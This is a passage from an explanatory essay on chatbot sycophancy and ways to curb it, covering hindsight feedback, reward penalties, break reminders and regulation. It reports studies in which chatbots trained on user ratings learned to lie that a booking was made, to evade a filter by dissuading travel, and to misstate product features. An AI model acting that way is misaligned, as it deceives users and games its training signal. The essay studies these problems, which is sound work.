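The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets for users but the booking system failed, and it learned to lie that it had made the booking. When the filter was added, it learned to talk users out of traveling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

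The users in these experiments were all simulated, and they were seeking permission for something harmful rather than craving praise. The background information described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, although Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such descriptions.

The same process could plausibly single out people who respond strongly to approval. If some users rate flattering replies more highly and return sooner after getting them, training on ratings and return visits will favor flattering those users, whether the cause is sensitization, loneliness or an ordinary fondness for praise. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information for recognizing them.

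Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the chatbot usually has no information about who will rate it. Developers could therefore rely more on ratings from people other than the user. However, outside raters don't know what a particular user needs, and they also prefer agreement. Developers could also check how a new version affects the people who change most, as well as the average user.

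### Asking for judgment later

Delayed feedback gives people time to find out whether the chatbot's advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with shopping advice in *RLHS*. They trained one chatbot on judgments made right after a conversation, and another on judgments made after the simulated customer had decided what to buy and learned whether the product met a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Language models played the customers and the judges in both cases.

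The outcome the customer learned about didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate judgments claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The other chatbot correctly said that none of the options had it.

The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one chatbot or the other.

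| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How often people regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

This resembles the earlier example of the two chatbots, except that here the immediate ratings were almost equal. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

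Personal advice is harder to check than the resolution of a television. If a chatbot approves a message to a user's sister and she takes offense, the message may have been tactless, or she may have had a bad day. Simulating her reaction would require a model of her that nobody has. The participants also learned the outcome within the same session, so the study provides little evidence about judgments after a month. Liang and colleagues gave models trained on the shopping task a standard test of sycophancy, on which lower scores are better. The hindsight model scored 0.667, the original model 0.685, and the model trained on immediate judgments 0.700. These differences are small.

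Hindsight feedback also addresses bad advice rather than craving, because a user could get good advice every time, endorse all of it later, and still feel a growing urge to ask.

Measures of wellbeing would reward benefit more directly. Kirk and colleagues used established questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The effects they found were very small, and small effects require large samples. As a rule of thumb, a reliable comparison of two versions needs about:

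*people per version = 16 / (difference in standard deviations)²*

Emotional health differed by 0.06 standard deviations between people who discussed personal topics and those who discussed politics. To detect a difference that small between two versions of a chatbot, a developer would need about 4,400 people per version, or fewer after adjusting for their wellbeing at the start. Large companies could recruit that many, but they couldn't score individual replies this way. Wellbeing is therefore better suited to comparing versions before release than to training on each answer. Asking users about their mental health would also mean collecting sensitive information.

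A chatbot could pass a wellbeing test and still increase users' wanting, much as friendliness in the British trial increased attachment without affecting emotional health. Developers would therefore need to measure wanting separately, for example by asking users how often they have tried and failed to cut down. Another possible signal is how many users choose to limit their future use when an app lets them, as many people did in the economists' experiment on social media.

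### Penalizing unearned praise

Developers can also reduce the approval itself. If repeated approval sensitizes people, fewer compliments should mean less exposure.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five terms. Four reward the model for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the information it has, keeping a consistent position and being factually correct, and the fifth discourages agreement. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user hints at an answer, a form of pressure the training didn't include.

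A penalty on agreement alone would make a chatbot contrary. Mohsin and colleagues therefore aim for a model that ignores social pressure but still responds to evidence. If a user asks about a plan, the model's verdict shouldn't change because he insists the plan is good, but it should change if he mentions that he has already saved the money for it.

Simple instructions can fail to make this distinction. *SWAY* (2026) found that plain instructions not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. One instruction it tested included the sentence "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." A premise can contain a relevant fact, so a model that followed that instruction too strictly would ignore useful information.

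Rephrasing a user's statement as a question can reduce sycophancy more than telling the model not to flatter. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same native language have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying certainty, from a plain claim to one beginning "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and statements, and two AI graders scored the replies for agreement, flattery and similar behavior. The models showed almost no sycophancy when asked questions, but they showed more in response to statements, and it increased as the user sounded more certain.

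The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. In their statistical analysis, where a lower score means less sycophancy, replies to the original statements scored 1.13. The score fell to 0.51 when they told the model not to be sycophantic, and to 0.16 when they had it rephrase the statement as a question first. It fell to −0.55 when one model rephrased the statement and passed only the question to another, which never saw how convinced the user was.

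Users can rephrase their own statements as questions, typing "Is this message to my sister fair?" instead of "I think this message is fair." But the experiment covered only single replies to invented prompts, and no users rated the replies. Overall sycophancy was low, with a median score of 1 out of 15. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing could subtly change a person's meaning. A user who writes "I'm convinced everyone hates me" may need a response to his distress more than an answer about whether everyone hates him.

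Fewer compliments might not reduce craving. Praise from a candid chatbot is rarer and more sincere, so each compliment might have a stronger effect than one from a flattering chatbot. To find out whether this outweighs the smaller number of compliments, researchers would have to track how much users of each kind of chatbot want approval over a period of months.

### What overcorrection would cost

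Flattering replies give people emotional support that they value. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rate the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued and capable. Ratings for practical advice did not differ significantly. Replacing flattery with neutrality may therefore deprive users of a good deal of comfort but little useful information.

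Much of that comfort could come from warmth that doesn't endorse anything. A chatbot can say an argument with a sister sounds painful without saying the user was right. Developers would have to check that a penalty on praise doesn't also remove this kind of sympathy, because a reward model that scores answers for agreement could easily score sympathy as agreement. Some people who rely on a chatbot for comfort, including the students who said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts, have few alternatives.

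Abrupt changes can also distress users. Those who grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o had become attached to the way it spoke, and a sudden correction would take that away even if the new version were better for them. Developers could change the tone gradually, or keep the familiar tone for existing users while correcting the chatbot's advice.

A developer who overrides users' requests for the sake of their long-term interests also risks paternalism. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant has to disregard one of her wishes, but if it refuses, it is at least following a rule she set herself. A chatbot that decided on its own that she was asking for too much reassurance, and began to withhold it, would have less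 justification.

### Time spent, prompts and breaks

Removing session length from the training objective takes away a direct incentive to make conversations hard to leave. Chai's experiment showed how effective training for engagement can be. But this change wouldn't stop flattery that comes from training on ratings, which probably contributed to the GPT-4o update's sycophancy.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had moved away from time spent as a goal and cared more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success. By contrast, a New York Times investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found that the company had optimized the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates.

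OpenAI also pays attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Many users do return because the chatbot is useful, but people also return to things they crave. In the example of the two chatbots, the flattering one did better on daily returns. OpenAI did not say whether it trains on returns or only monitors them. Monitoring is safer, because training would push the chatbot toward whatever brings people back. In the same post, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, which would help to distinguish usefulness from craving.

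The case for limiting unpredictable rewards comes from the gambling research, and such limits have not been tested on chatbots. A broad rule would also be hard to apply, because the easiest way for a developer to comply would be to make the chatbot approve of everything.

A narrower rule could cover rewards that a company schedules itself, such as randomly timed messages, surprise bonuses and locked pictures. It could also cover the "one more thing" messages that some companion apps send when a user says goodbye. Users would lose little from such a ban. Some people want a chatbot to check on them, but the company could let them choose the time.

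California considered a rule of this kind in an early draft of Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots. The draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed the clause before the governor signed the bill in October 2025. The signed version instead requires companies to remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours of continuing use. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use for users of any age. The draft rules also prohibited companies from designing human-like AI services with the goal of causing dependence or replacing social contact.

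In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a reminder helps if it returns control to the user's deliberate side. The user who wanted five exchanges but had nine would need the reminder around the sixth. A reminder after two or three hours would miss both him and someone who checks the chatbot forty times a day for a minute each time. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions, with a button that lets the user keep chatting. The button respects the user's choice, but someone acting on an urge can press it without thinking.

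Breaks should reduce craving in the long run if an opponent process causes it, but they may have no effect, or even increase it, if sensitization is the cause. Developers should therefore test break reminders by measuring people's urges over the following weeks as well as how quickly they close the app.

### Letting users choose the style

People don't always choose what they say they want. This complicates the case for letting users pick a chatbot's style, which seems to avoid paternalism because people who want candor can have it. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support they would consider important when discussing a personal situation. Some answered about a chatbot and others about someone close to them. Those asked about a chatbot considered emotional support less important by 0.77 standard deviations, and support that made them feel valued less important by 0.64.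 Yet most of the people who tried all three styles without labels chose the sycophantic one.

The two groups answered different questions, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. People may have found they enjoyed a kind of support they hadn't expected from a machine. But the pattern also fits the two-decision-maker model, in which a person chooses one thing on reflection and another while the chips are in front of him.

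The timing of the choice could therefore matter as much as the options. A user who picks a style in the settings while calm is more likely to choose on reflection than one who switches to a kinder voice after a hurtful reply. An app could delay a change of style until the next day, or ask users once a month whether the style still suits them. This would be somewhat inconvenient for people who know what they want.

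In the British trial, friendly versions of the chatbot moved people's view of it 14 points toward "friend" on a scale that started at "tool", an effect that users who select a friendly voice probably don't expect. The people who choose the most flattering style may also be those most affected by approval, so letting users choose the tone could expose the people at greatest risk to the most flattery.

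Developers could reduce this risk by letting users choose how warm a chatbot sounds without changing its judgments. A user could pick a gentle chatbot or a brisk one, and either would tell him that the message to his sister was unfair. The American trial varied flattery without changing the tone, so flattery and tone are at least partly separable. But training for warmth can also increase sycophancy, so developers would have to test the chatbot's judgments separately in each tone.
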